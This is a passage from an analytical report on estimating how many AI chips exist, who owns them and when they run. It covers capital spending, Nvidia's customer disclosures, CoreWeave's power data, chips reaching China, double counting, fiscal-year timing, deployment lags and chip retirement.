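Even a correct estimate of spending on chips can mislead if prices have changed. Microsoft gave the clearest figure in April 2026, when Hood said higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion plan for the year. Epoch AI puts the company's 2025 capex at about $110 billion, so nearly a third of the planned increase would buy no additional equipment.

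The extra $25 billion adds 15% to the other $165 billion, but the effect on servers is larger because little of the extra is likely to be for buildings. Hood said that a price effect of this size meant that spending leaned more toward short-lived assets. If two thirds of the $190 billion was for short-lived assets, that part came to $127 billion, and the same equipment would have cost $102 billion at the old prices, an average increase of about 25%. This average covers CPUs and storage as well as AI chips, so it doesn't measure the change in GPU prices, although memory is a large part of the cost of all of them.

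The timing of payments can also distort capex growth. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips every quarter and starts paying one quarter earlier, perhaps because suppliers want deposits. In the first year it makes five quarterly payments instead of four, and its cash capex rises from $40 billion to $50 billion with no extra chips delivered. Capex returns to $40 billion the next year, which could look like a cutback.

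Microsoft's figures allow a partial check for this because it reports both cash payments and total capex. In the quarter to March 2026, it paid $30.9 billion in cash, about the same as its capex. Capex also included finance leases, so the cash payments must have exceeded the value of the purchased goods it received. Hood attributed this to the gap between delivery and payment, but didn't say whether Microsoft was settling old bills or paying in advance. Alphabet's capex figure counts only cash, so it doesn't allow the same comparison.

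Construction has a similar effect, because a building adds no computing power until it has chips in it. Alphabet spent nearly $18 billion on data centers in the third quarter of 2026, about 35% of its infrastructure spending. Some of those data centers will house chips that Alphabet buys in 2027 or later.

Chip spending can also grow faster than total capex. At Microsoft, short-lived assets made up about two thirds of the $41 billion of capex in the quarter to June 2026 and three quarters of the $45.2 billion in the next. Spending on them rose by about 24%, from $27.3 billion to $33.9 billion, while total capex rose by only 10%. The change in lease accounting took effect between those quarters and probably explains some of the fall in long-lived spending. It affects the growth in short-lived spending less, though that growth includes any further price increases.

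Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, which counters the effect of higher component prices. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 100,000 Blackwells at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, equal about 250,000 H100e. At the average price of $37,200 we used above for early Blackwells, each H100e cost about $15,000, compared with $28,200 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. A dollar therefore bought almost twice as much rated computing power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in July that the Maia 200 gives 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in the company's fleet.

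An analyst can combine these effects by dividing the growth factor for chip spending by the growth factor for prices, then multiplying by the improvement in computing per dollar at constant prices. If spending rises 70%, prices rise 25% and new chips deliver 50% more per constant dollar, computing power grows by a factor of 1.7 / 1.25 × 1.5, or about 2. Without the better chips it would grow by only 36%. A forecast that assumed computing power would grow in line with spending would be too low in the first case and too high in the second.

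Only improvements in hardware belong in that calculation. Nadella also said that Microsoft had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant since the start of the year by optimizing hardware and software together, and Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Gains like these mostly let a company serve more users with the chips it already has. Including them in an estimate of purchased computing power would make the fleet look several times larger than it is.

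## Working out who owns the chips

Capital spending shows roughly how many chips a company could have afforded. To estimate how many Nvidia chips the company owns, an analyst also needs to know its share of Nvidia's sales, but Nvidia doesn't publish sales by customer name. Nvidia does disclose what percentage of its revenue came from each of its largest buyers, though these buyers are often not the companies that will run the chips.

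### Direct and indirect customers

In its fiscal 2026 annual report, Nvidia attributed 22% of total revenue to one "direct customer" and 14% to another. Direct customers buy from Nvidia itself. Some are cloud companies or AI developers, but others are distributors or server assemblers, which pass the chips on. Nvidia calls the companies that buy through these intermediaries indirect customers.

In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers known only as A and B provided 23% and 16% of revenue. Fortune (2025) pointed out that they might not have been the final users. TechSpot reported that two indirect customers, buying mainly through A and B, each accounted for more than 10%. Counting these as four separate buyers would give a total of at least 59% of revenue and count many chips twice.

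Other parts of the accounts can sometimes narrow down who a customer is. The 22% customer spent about $47.5 billion in fiscal 2026. That is more than the $42.3 billion Nvidia received from all customers headquartered in Taiwan, the home of Foxconn, and far more than it received from China. The customer must therefore be American, but it could be either an assembler such as Dell or a hyperscaler.

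Direct customers' shares of Nvidia's sales can also change when ownership of the chips doesn't, because a hyperscaler may move its orders to another assembler. In the first half of fiscal 2027, the three largest direct customers had shares of 16%, 15% and 13%, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). These shares don't show that ownership became less concentrated.

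### Dividing the hyperscalers' half

Nvidia's remarks about types of customer are more useful. Its executives said that large cloud providers accounted for about half of the company's data-center revenue for most of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that these figures include purchases through assemblers, and that "large cloud providers" means Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta isn't on that list because it didn't rent out computing.

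Epoch AI divides the half among companies using Bloomberg analysts' estimates of their shares of Nvidia's total revenue and Omdia's estimates of their chip numbers. It uses only the proportions between the five companies from Omdia's numbers, which it scales to add up to 45% of total revenue.

| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, scaled | Epoch AI, share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
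|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | Not given | 125,000 | 4.7% | About 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI averages the two sources and divides by 0.88, because data centers provided about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Microsoft's 19% of total revenue becomes roughly 21% of data-center revenue. Google's 8% looks a little high because it is calculated from 7% of total revenue, which is above both estimates in the table and matches only an earlier Bloomberg estimate.

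For 2025, Epoch AI adjusted these shares to fit Nvidia's remarks. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had 37% between them in 2024. If their shares had not changed and the large cloud providers now had 50%, Oracle would need the other 13%, which is too much for a company with half of Meta's capex. Epoch AI therefore raised Oracle's share and also slightly raised Amazon's and Google's. For Meta, it used the 13% suggested by capex.

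Oracle's share is the least certain. Epoch AI checked it against the roughly 250,000 H100e at OpenAI's Abilene site in September 2025. A share of 7 to 8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of the year. About half would then have gone to its largest project, which is plausible. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for Abilene, but this figure is less helpful. It comes to $100,000 a chip, about twice what a complete rack costs per chip, so the $40 billion probably covered something else too.

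#### Comparing the shares with Nvidia's own split

Epoch AI's 2025 shares for the five companies add up to about 60%. In the first version of its customer split, from May 2026, Nvidia attributed 54.5% of its fiscal 2026 data-center revenue to "Hyperscale" customers, a total of $105.6 billion over the four quarters. If that category covers the same five companies, Epoch AI's shares are about 9% too high on average.

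Nvidia originally said that large cloud providers alone made up "just under 50%" of data-center revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Its May 2026 table gives 45% for Hyperscale in the same quarter, though that category also includes the largest consumer internet companies and so should have a higher share. Nvidia must have changed which companies or sales it counts, so combining its figures from different years is risky.

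Nvidia moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale in the August 2026 version of its table, which puts that category at 64% for fiscal 2026. Subtracting the old table's figures from the new ones shows that the company's purchases were $6.1 billion in fiscal 2025 and $18.1 billion in fiscal 2026. Its quarterly purchases in fiscal 2026 ranged from $0.3 billion to $8.4 billion, so an analyst who assumed a steady share would have been badly wrong in some quarters.

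The investor Gene Munster thinks the company is SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, according to Benzinga (2026), but the numbers don't fit very well. Munster put SpaceX at roughly 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, while the moved company's $5.2 billion was over 6%. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Even at $28,200 each, the average Hopper price in fiscal 2025, those would have cost $15.5 billion, or about $19 billion with networking, which is less than the moved company's $24 billion over two years. If Munster is right, SpaceX probably had a lot of hardware that wasn't running yet, or Epoch AI's estimate is too low.

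Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of data-center revenue in the latest quarter, according to figures from secwatch.observer. In August, Nvidia's chief financial officer said about half of the data-center business came from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Their share in the table for that quarter is 45%, so using "half" would understate what the hyperscalers bought by about $4 billion.

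### From a share of revenue to a number of chips

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue isn't quite its share of chips. US hyperscalers had no reason to buy the H20, which made up about 13% of Nvidia's hardware revenue in fiscal 2025. Microsoft's 21% of hardware revenue was therefore about 24% of the revenue excluding the H20 (0.21 / 0.87). If Microsoft received the same share of the 2.67 million Hopper chips estimated for that year, it got about 640,000.

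Omdia's count for Microsoft was only 485,000, a quarter less. Its count for Meta, 224,000, also looks low. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 Hoppers that year, though it never confirmed that it bought that many. Either Omdia missed some purchases or the estimate of Nvidia's total sales is too high, and using only Omdia's proportions hides the disagreement.

Large buyers also get discounts. Suppose they buy a fraction *h* of all chips and pay a fraction *d* less than the full price *P* that everyone else pays. The average price is then:

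h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

A large buyer pays P(1 − d). Dividing the average price by this gives the number of chips it gets for each one that the average price would suggest:

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less than neoclouds for Hopper and Blackwell servers. With *h* at 50%, the correction factor is 0.975 / 0.95, or about 1.03, for a 5% discount and 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, for a 10% discount. Hyperscalers therefore own about 3 to 6% more chips than an uncorrected estimate from their spending would show. For Meta in 2025, the correction raises the earlier estimate from 510,000–590,000 chips to 520,000–620,000.

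The discount doesn't change Nvidia's total sales, so the other buyers must have fewer chips than the average price suggests. They pay P instead of the average, P(1 − hd), so they get 2.5 to 5% fewer. An analyst who raises the hyperscalers' counts without lowering the others' will count more chips than Nvidia sold.

### CoreWeave

For CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, there is no need to start from Nvidia's revenue. Its March 2025 prospectus gave both its number of GPUs and its power capacity:

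| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 megawatts |
| Added in 2024 | 197,000 | 290 megawatts |

Dividing 290 megawatts by 197,000 chips gives 1,472 watts per chip. Nearly all the chips added that year were H100s and H200s, so this is a good estimate of the power one of them needs in a working data center. The chip is rated at 700 watts, and the rest goes to other computing equipment, such as the server's CPUs and networking. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power, which excludes cooling. Epoch's separate estimate from server specifications, 1,454 watts per chip, supports that assumption.

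CoreWeave stopped giving chip counts in 2025 but kept reporting power, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Dividing the extra 490 megawatts by 1,472 watts per chip gives 333,000 chips. That is too high because most of the new chips were Blackwells, which use more power. Epoch AI estimates 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300, so the same power would run about 236,000 B200s or 217,000 B300s.

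The number of chips depends on the mix of chip types, which CoreWeave doesn't disclose. Epoch AI assumes the mix matched Nvidia's sales outside China, with a delay of a quarter at the start of the year and about five weeks at the end. This gives around 247,000 chips (90% interval 237,000 to 258,000), equivalent to 508,000 to 556,000 H100s. Using the Hopper figure of 1,472 watts for every chip would overstate the number of chips by about a third and understate their computing power by more than a third.

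The interval is probably too narrow, because the simulation always assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as everyone else. If it had installed only B300s, the count would be well below the bottom of the range. But two checks suggest the error isn't large. At assumed rents of $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell, with 80% of the chips in use, the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Applying the computing power per megawatt estimated for Abilene to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts gives 734,000 H100e, 6% below Epoch AI's total of 781,000. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's holdings at 852,000 H100e when it includes chips bought but not yet installed.

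Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips has no identified owner after subtracting the shares of the hyperscalers, SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and official sales to China. Smaller neoclouds may hold most of it. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-center revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the US, but private neoclouds own many of these projects, so adding sovereign AI to neoclouds would count some chips twice.

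### Chips that end up in China

Nvidia publishes revenue by its customers' country, not by where the chips are. It used to classify sales by billing address, and Singapore's total was large because companies handled invoices there for goods that went elsewhere. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and revised earlier years to match. The annual report no longer lists Singapore separately.

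The change raised China's share of fiscal 2025 revenue from about 13% to 19%, or $25 billion. The roughly $8 billion difference doesn't mean more chips went to China, because a Chinese company can buy chips for a data center in Malaysia, and a Chinese assembler can sell servers to a customer in Europe.

In fiscal 2026, Nvidia reported $19.7 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. Dividing that by the H20's price of about $12,200 would give 1.6 million chips, which is far too high. H20 sales nearly stopped after the US restricted them in April 2025, and the $4.6 billion sold in the first quarter comes to only about 380,000 chips. Most of the other revenue must have come from gaming cards, other products, or chips for use outside China.

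Sales through Taiwan have a similar problem. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the US and Europe. It doesn't give a location for the remaining 24%, which could be as much as $10 billion.

Epoch AI's median estimate of official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The US began allowing H200 sales in December 2025, but *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 have arrived. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips add about 10% to the official total.

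#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding official sales gives roughly 0.7 to 2 million H100e of Nvidia computing power. Smuggled chips would make up 43% to 80% of that. These chips don't affect the world total, because Nvidia had already recorded their sale. Most appear to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, so the analyst has to reassign them from unidentified owners to China.

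Reports about individual companies are hard to turn into a total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's audit found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The roughly 50,000 chips the audit didn't find would be 50,000 H100e if they were Hoppers, or about 125,000 if they were Blackwells, so even a definite answer about where they went would hardly narrow Epoch AI's range.

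Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off in 2025, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At $34,000 to $49,000 a chip, that would be 16,000 to 23,000 chips. Nvidia may therefore not know who all its customers are.

Grunewald also cites a report that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of these may be the same chips that Megaspeed imported, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

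Power needs can help test some of these cases. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. At $40,000 a chip, that is around 62,500 chips, which would need 130 megawatts at the B200 figure used for CoreWeave. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-center capacity, so it is doubtful that all the servers stayed there.

Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so these would count as Singaporean. A count by location would list any chips in Malaysia as Malaysian, and a count by user would list them all as Chinese. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of the AI computing available to China, and a count by owner would miss this share.

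## Double counting and timing errors

Any one total should include a rented chip only once, however analysts classify it. Analysts can easily count a chip twice because each company that handles it records its own payment, usually at a different price and often in a different quarter.

### One rack in several sets of accounts

This table uses an NVL72 rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips as an example. The dates are hypothetical, with plausible gaps between the steps, and the amounts come from published estimates.

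| Date | Event | Amount | Per chip | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | TSMC and the memory makers supply the parts | $0.46 million | $6,400 | Suppliers' revenue, third quarter of 2025 |
| October 20, 2025 | Nvidia delivers the chips to a server assembler | $2.7 million | $37,200 | Nvidia's compute revenue, third quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| December 1, 2025 | The assembler delivers the rack to a cloud company | $3.2–3.5 million | $44,000–49,000 | Assembler's revenue and cloud company's capex, fourth quarter of 2025 |
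| January 19, 2026 | The rack starts running, and an AI developer starts renting it | $1.9 million a year | $26,280 a year | Cloud company's revenue and developer's expenses, 2026 |

The production cost comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Of the $6,400, memory makes up $2,900, packaging $1,100, losses from failed packages about $1,000, and the processor dies $900. The estimate leaves out the rack's CPUs, cooling and cables. Nvidia's $2.7 million excludes networking, which could add as much as about $0.6 million.

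Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimated that a hyperscaler pays $3.1 million for a GB200 NVL72 rack alone and $3.9 million with storage, extra networking and other items. The rent is assumed to be $3 an hour for each of the rack's 72 chips, all year. An August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey, cited by Epoch AI, found a slightly higher price of $3.30 on three-year contracts.

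Adding the four amounts, with $3.35 million for the rack, gives $8.4 million. At $37,200 a chip, that total implies 225 chips, about three times the real number. If the analyst also adds the assembler's revenue and the cloud company's rental income, the total reaches $13.6 million, or 366 chips.

Adding a cloud company's capex to its tenant's computing budget is a more tempting mistake. For this rack, the two come to $5.2 million in the first year, 56% more than the cloud company spent. Over five years, the developer would pay $9.5 million in rent, bringing the total to almost $13 million. But the rent doesn't represent any more chips, because the cloud company is using it to recover the cost of the same rack.

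Oracle's capex was about $35 billion for the year to November 2025, and OpenAI's reported cloud bill was $16.3 billion for 2025. Adding them to get $51 billion of computing would also be double counting, because OpenAI was paying Oracle, Microsoft and others to use chips already included in those companies' capex.

Adding a company's depreciation to its capital spending counts the same equipment twice, because depreciation spreads the purchase price over the years the company uses the equipment. SpaceX, for example, reported that its GPU depreciation rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, but those chips were already included in capital spending when SpaceX bought them.

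### Counting at one level

An analyst can avoid these errors by choosing one transaction in the chain, counting each chip there, and using the other accounts only as checks. For a world total, the best choice is usually the chip designer's sale, because each chip passes through it once and Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. The final purchase is the best choice for measuring who owns the chips, and the rental is best for measuring who uses them, or the internal allocation if a company uses its own chips.

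Dividing each amount in the table by its own price per chip gives 72 chips. The four amounts are estimates of the same chips, so it makes sense to compare them but not to add them.

The price per chip has to come from the same level as the amount spent. Dividing the cloud company's $3.35 million by Nvidia's $37,200 gives 90 chips, a quarter too many. The error would be larger for Nvidia's newer Rubin generation. *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*, from Tom's Hardware, cites Morgan Stanley estimates of about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack and $55,000 for each GPU inside it. Dividing the rack price by the GPU price gives 142 GPUs, almost twice as many as the rack contains.

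Estimating chip counts from rental prices needs even more care. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a hyperscaler pays $1.86 per chip-hour to buy and run a GB200 rack, or about $1.2 million a year. An analyst who divided that internal cost by the $3 rental price would find only 45 chips. A high rent can cause an overcount. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month, which is over $11 per GPU-hour. An analyst who assumed $3 an hour would estimate 420,000 GPUs.

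An estimate of how many chips a company uses can correctly include both the chips it owns and the chips it rents, as Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's AI lab does. But a table covering several companies must then subtract the rented chips from their owners' totals. For example, Anthropic has rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, about 280,000 H100e, since May 2026. A table of users that lists Colossus 1 under Anthropic and SpaceX's whole fleet of 1.4 million H100e under SpaceX counts Colossus 1 twice.

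The same computing can be counted three times. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, or about $3.7 billion. If Microsoft used the computing it rented from CoreWeave to serve its own cloud customers, that computing appeared in CoreWeave's capex, Microsoft's costs and the customers' budgets.

Nvidia's annual report also mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. Nvidia received that revenue from Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies, so adding OpenAI to a list of buyers that includes them would count the same revenue twice.

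Epoch AI (2026) found a double-counting error in its own data on chip owners. It listed Oracle's Nvidia chips separately but didn't properly subtract them from the "Other" category. This raised the estimated world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, until Epoch AI corrected it in April 2026. The correction brought the total for owners back in line with the total for chip sales. Any analyst with both sets of figures can compare the totals to check for this kind of error.

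#### Chips that Nvidia sells and rents back

When Nvidia rents back chips it sold to Oracle or a neocloud, its compute revenue includes both the original sale and the income from its own cloud customers.

Suppose Nvidia sells the chips in our example for $2.7 million, rents the rack back, and charges its own customers $2.5 million to use it for a year. Its compute revenue from the rack is then $5.2 million, which would give an estimate of 140 chips. The effect on the world total is small, because Nvidia's combined software and cloud income was about $2 billion in 2024. Even if all of that came from the cloud service, dividing it by the average Hopper price of $28,200 would add only 71,000 chips to a count of 4 million.

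Estimates of who owns chips can also double count them. If an analyst assigns Nvidia a fleet based on the size of its cloud business, chips owned by Oracle and the neoclouds will be counted under both their owners and Nvidia. Epoch AI knows of no large data centers that Nvidia owns and runs itself.

Overlapping gigawatt announcements and purchases that suppliers help fund can also make one group of chips look like several.

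### Fiscal years and calendar years

Some of the largest timing errors come from confusing fiscal years with calendar years. Nvidia's fiscal 2025, for example, fell mostly in calendar 2024. An analyst who mistakes it for calendar 2025 will use data-center revenue of $115 billion instead of about $194 billion, which is 41% too low.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) uses "Q3 2026" for the period NVIDIA calls the third quarter of fiscal 2027. NVIDIA's third quarter of fiscal 2026 was a year earlier, with revenue of $57.0 billion, so anyone who looks up "Q3 2026" in a table of NVIDIA's results will find a number about half as large.

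The headline figure also doesn't quite match the calendar quarter. Nvidia's quarter ran for 91 days to October 25, and only 66 of them were in July, August or September. If sales were constant within each reporting period, revenue for the calendar quarter would be 66/91 of $115.8 billion plus 26/91 of the previous quarter's $96.2 billion, or about $111 billion.

The constant-sales assumption is less reliable when a chip has just launched. Nvidia sold about 300,000 Blackwells in the quarter that ended on January 26, 2025. Spreading those sales evenly over the quarter puts 71%, or about 210,000, in calendar 2024. If sales instead rose in a straight line from zero, only 51%, or about 150,000, would fall in 2024. The difference is 60,000 chips, or about 150,000 H100e.

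A dataset's first period can also be misleading. The first row of Epoch AI's Nvidia data shows 147,645 A100s for the first quarter of 2022, but Nvidia's fiscal quarter began on January 31, so the figure leaves out nearly all of January. At the same daily rate, the full quarter would have been about 221,000. Epoch AI flags the row as incomplete, but someone who copied the number without the flag would see a false jump in sales the next quarter.

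Until January 2026, the tables behind Epoch AI's sales estimates also listed some chips by fiscal quarter and others by calendar quarter or longer periods. Epoch AI (2026) then converted them all to calendar quarters, though its graphs already included this adjustment. Anyone using an older copy of the tables should check each row's start and end dates.

### From sale to first use

Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer, which is often a server assembler. Nvidia estimates which hyperscalers will get the chips, but those estimates don't account for the time the assembler takes to build and deliver the servers. Epoch AI therefore warns that its figures may overstate what hyperscalers bought in a particular quarter.

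US securities regulators are examining Nvidia's accounting, according to press reports cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, and its focus is not public. Analysts have no reason to change their chip counts yet, but if the inquiry led Nvidia to change when it books revenue, revenue-based estimates would move some chips from one quarter to another.

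After assembly, the servers may wait for a building or for electricity, and technicians then have to install, connect and test them. There is little detailed evidence on how long this takes. Epoch AI assumes the full deployment lag is between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

Much of the public evidence comes from CoreWeave. In early 2025, it told investors that hardware took about three months to install. On its fourth-quarter earnings call, executives said the company had deployed over 50,000 Grace Blackwell chips "within weeks of receiving access to the requisite data center infrastructure." Epoch AI models CoreWeave's lag as one quarter in the first half of 2025, 0.8 quarters in the third quarter and 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks, in the fourth.

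The executives' statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured from when the data center was ready. The chips could have been in storage for months before that, and CoreWeave had reported delays only one quarter earlier.

Epoch AI also makes a financial argument for the shorter lag. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the fourth quarter, enough for about 120,000 Blackwells. Buying them a quarter early, at $30,000 to $40,000 each, would have tied up $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion in idle equipment. So CoreWeave had a strong reason to avoid long waits, but it couldn't fully control when power and buildings became available.

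Product launches offer some evidence of a lag of about one quarter. CoreWeave made GB200 racks generally available in February 2025, soon after Nvidia first reported substantial Blackwell revenue. It deployed GB300 racks in July, after B300 sales had begun in the second quarter. But these dates describe the first few racks at a company with early access to new chips, so other buyers may have waited longer.

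Problems with a new product can delay the whole industry at once. Overheating reportedly delayed many GB200 racks for months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received them, so an unusually large share of the chips sold by then weren't running. Estimates that assume a typical lag between sale and use will overstate the number of chips running in a period like this.

A rack can also be running without being ready for every kind of work. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the connections inside the racks were unreliable. They expected considerable improvement by the end of the year. By August, Nvidia had already been selling Blackwell chips in large numbers for at least two full quarters. An estimate of the chips developers could use for their largest training runs that summer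 should probably have excluded most of these, even if cloud companies had switched them on.

### How the lag changes the total

Epoch AI allows for a lag between the sale of a chip and its use, so it estimates the number of chips running on a given date as the total sold by one lag earlier. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, it estimates that 16 million were running if the lag is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. A lag of half a quarter would give roughly 18 million.

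The effect of the lag depends on how fast sales are growing. If the total number of chips sold grows by a factor of *G* each year and the lag is *L* quarters, the share that is running is:

G^(−L/4)

If the total triples each year, the share of it that is running is 76% with a one-quarter lag and 58% with a two-quarter lag. If it doubles, the shares are 84% and 71%. Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025 and Meta's about 2.8-fold, so Epoch AI's median estimate of the running share at the end of that year is lower for Google (69%) than for Meta (about 75%), even though it assumes the same range of lags for both.

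The gap also grows in absolute terms. If the makers have sold 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, the middle of the range suggested earlier, that would be 2.5 times the total a year before. A one-quarter lag would then leave about 10 million H100e sold but not running, which equals the computing power of all the chips sold worldwide by some point in the first half of 2025.

Applying one lag to every chip is another source of error. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips start running a year after sale and the rest start almost immediately. If 20 million H100e have been sold and the total triples each year, 6.7 million had been sold a year ago. The number now running is one third of 20 million plus two thirds of 6.7 million, or 11.1 million. Applying the median lag of one year to all the chips gives only 6.7 million, and even the average lag of eight months gives 9.6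 million. When sales are growing fast, chips that start quickly make up a large share of those running, and a single lag leaves some of them out.

Some published figures already include part of the lag. Epoch AI counts most companies' chips when they are sold, but it counts those of xAI, now SpaceXAI, largely when the data centers open. An analyst who adjusts every company's count in that dataset for deployment lag will therefore adjust SpaceXAI's twice. Adjusting Amazon's count of "landed" Trainium2 chips may cause the same error.

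The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) confuses chips sold with chips running. It reported in January that "global computing capacity" exceeded 15 million H100e, citing a database that counts chips sold. The claim may still have been true when it came out, because the database was missing Nvidia's latest sales. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the missing sales roughly offset the chips that weren't running yet. If the lag was two quarters, the headline was wrong.

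### Retired and broken chips

Cumulative sales also include chips that have failed or that their owners have switched off. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years but doesn't subtract retired chips, because recent sales make up most of the total.

Nvidia's revenue supports this choice. Its compute revenue of $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, mostly from A100s, corresponds to about 900,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100e. The $38.9 billion of fiscal 2024 adds at most about 1.2 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all these chips by the end of 2025, the world total of 20 million H100e would fall by less than 8%. The number of individual chips would fall by a larger share, at least 10%, because the older chips were slower.

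Retirements will matter more if growth slows. If all chips last *T* years and cumulative sales grow by a factor of *G* each year, the retired share of everything sold is 1/G^T. With a four-year life, that is about 1% if cumulative sales triple each year, but about 20% if they grow by only 50% a year.

CoreWeave's disclosures contain some indirect evidence that it retired chips early. It had 17,000 GPUs and 10 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2022, and during 2023 its fleet grew by 36,000 GPUs and 60 megawatts. If it had kept all the old chips, the new ones would have used 1,667 watts each, well above the 1,472 watts per chip implied by its 2024 figures. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of the old fleet, which would mean about 44,500 new chips using 65 megawatts, or 1,460 watts each. That is close to the 2024 figure, which makes the assumption plausible, though rounding in the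 power figures could explain some of the gap between 1,667 and 1,472 watts.

Companies that are short of power have a reason to replace old chips early. A megawatt of IT power can run about 340 H100e of A100s or about 1,200 H100e of GB200s. But rental prices rose by around 30% in early 2026, so old chips could still earn their owners money. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire no chips in 2026.

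Accounting lives are a poor guide to when chips stop working. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that Microsoft, Google and Oracle write off AI servers over four to six years, Amazon over four or five and CoreWeave over six. A chip bought in 2022 could be fully written off and still be running.

Breakdowns are less of a problem for counts based on revenue. Wing mentions a three-year warranty on the rack. If Nvidia replaces a failed chip for free, it books no new sale, so the count stays correct. But the replacement still uses memory and packaging, so an estimate based on those components would count both the old chip and the new one.

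### Signs of an error in a published estimate

A reader can often find these errors without rebuilding the whole estimate:

- The estimate describes "capacity" or "installed" chips, but its source counts sales or shipments. At recent growth rates, a one-quarter lag makes the number of running chips 20 to 25% lower.
- A quarter or year has no end date. "Q3 2026" could refer to two Nvidia quarters a year apart.
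- The chips assigned to individual owners or users add up to more than the makers had sold by the same date.
- One company's expense is another company's revenue, and the total includes both. Any figure for "AI spending" that combines capex with cloud revenue has this problem.
- The fleet has too much computing power for its electricity. An H100 fleet provides about 690 H100e per megawatt of IT power and a GB200 fleet about 1,200. If someone claims that a mixed fleet of Nvidia chips provided 1,500 at the end of 2025, the estimate probably includes chips that weren't running or counts some twice. Rubin will raise this limit.
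- The total jumps when the method changes. If an estimate rises by several percent after its author lists a new owner separately, the author may have forgotten to remove that company's chips from "Other".

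## Announced deals, order backlogs and supplier financing

The methods so far count chips already made or sold. To estimate how many will exist in 2027 or 2028, analysts have to use announcements, orders and contracts, which vary a lot in how binding they are. The table lists them roughly from least to most binding.

| Evidence | Who is bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Usually nobody, until the parties sign a final contract | Nvidia and OpenAI's 10-gigawatt plan of September 2025 |
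| Option | Only the party that granted it | Nvidia's right to back 3.8 more gigawatts in Ohio |
| Purchase order | The buyer, though it can often cancel or reschedule | Anthropic's $21 billion of TPU orders |
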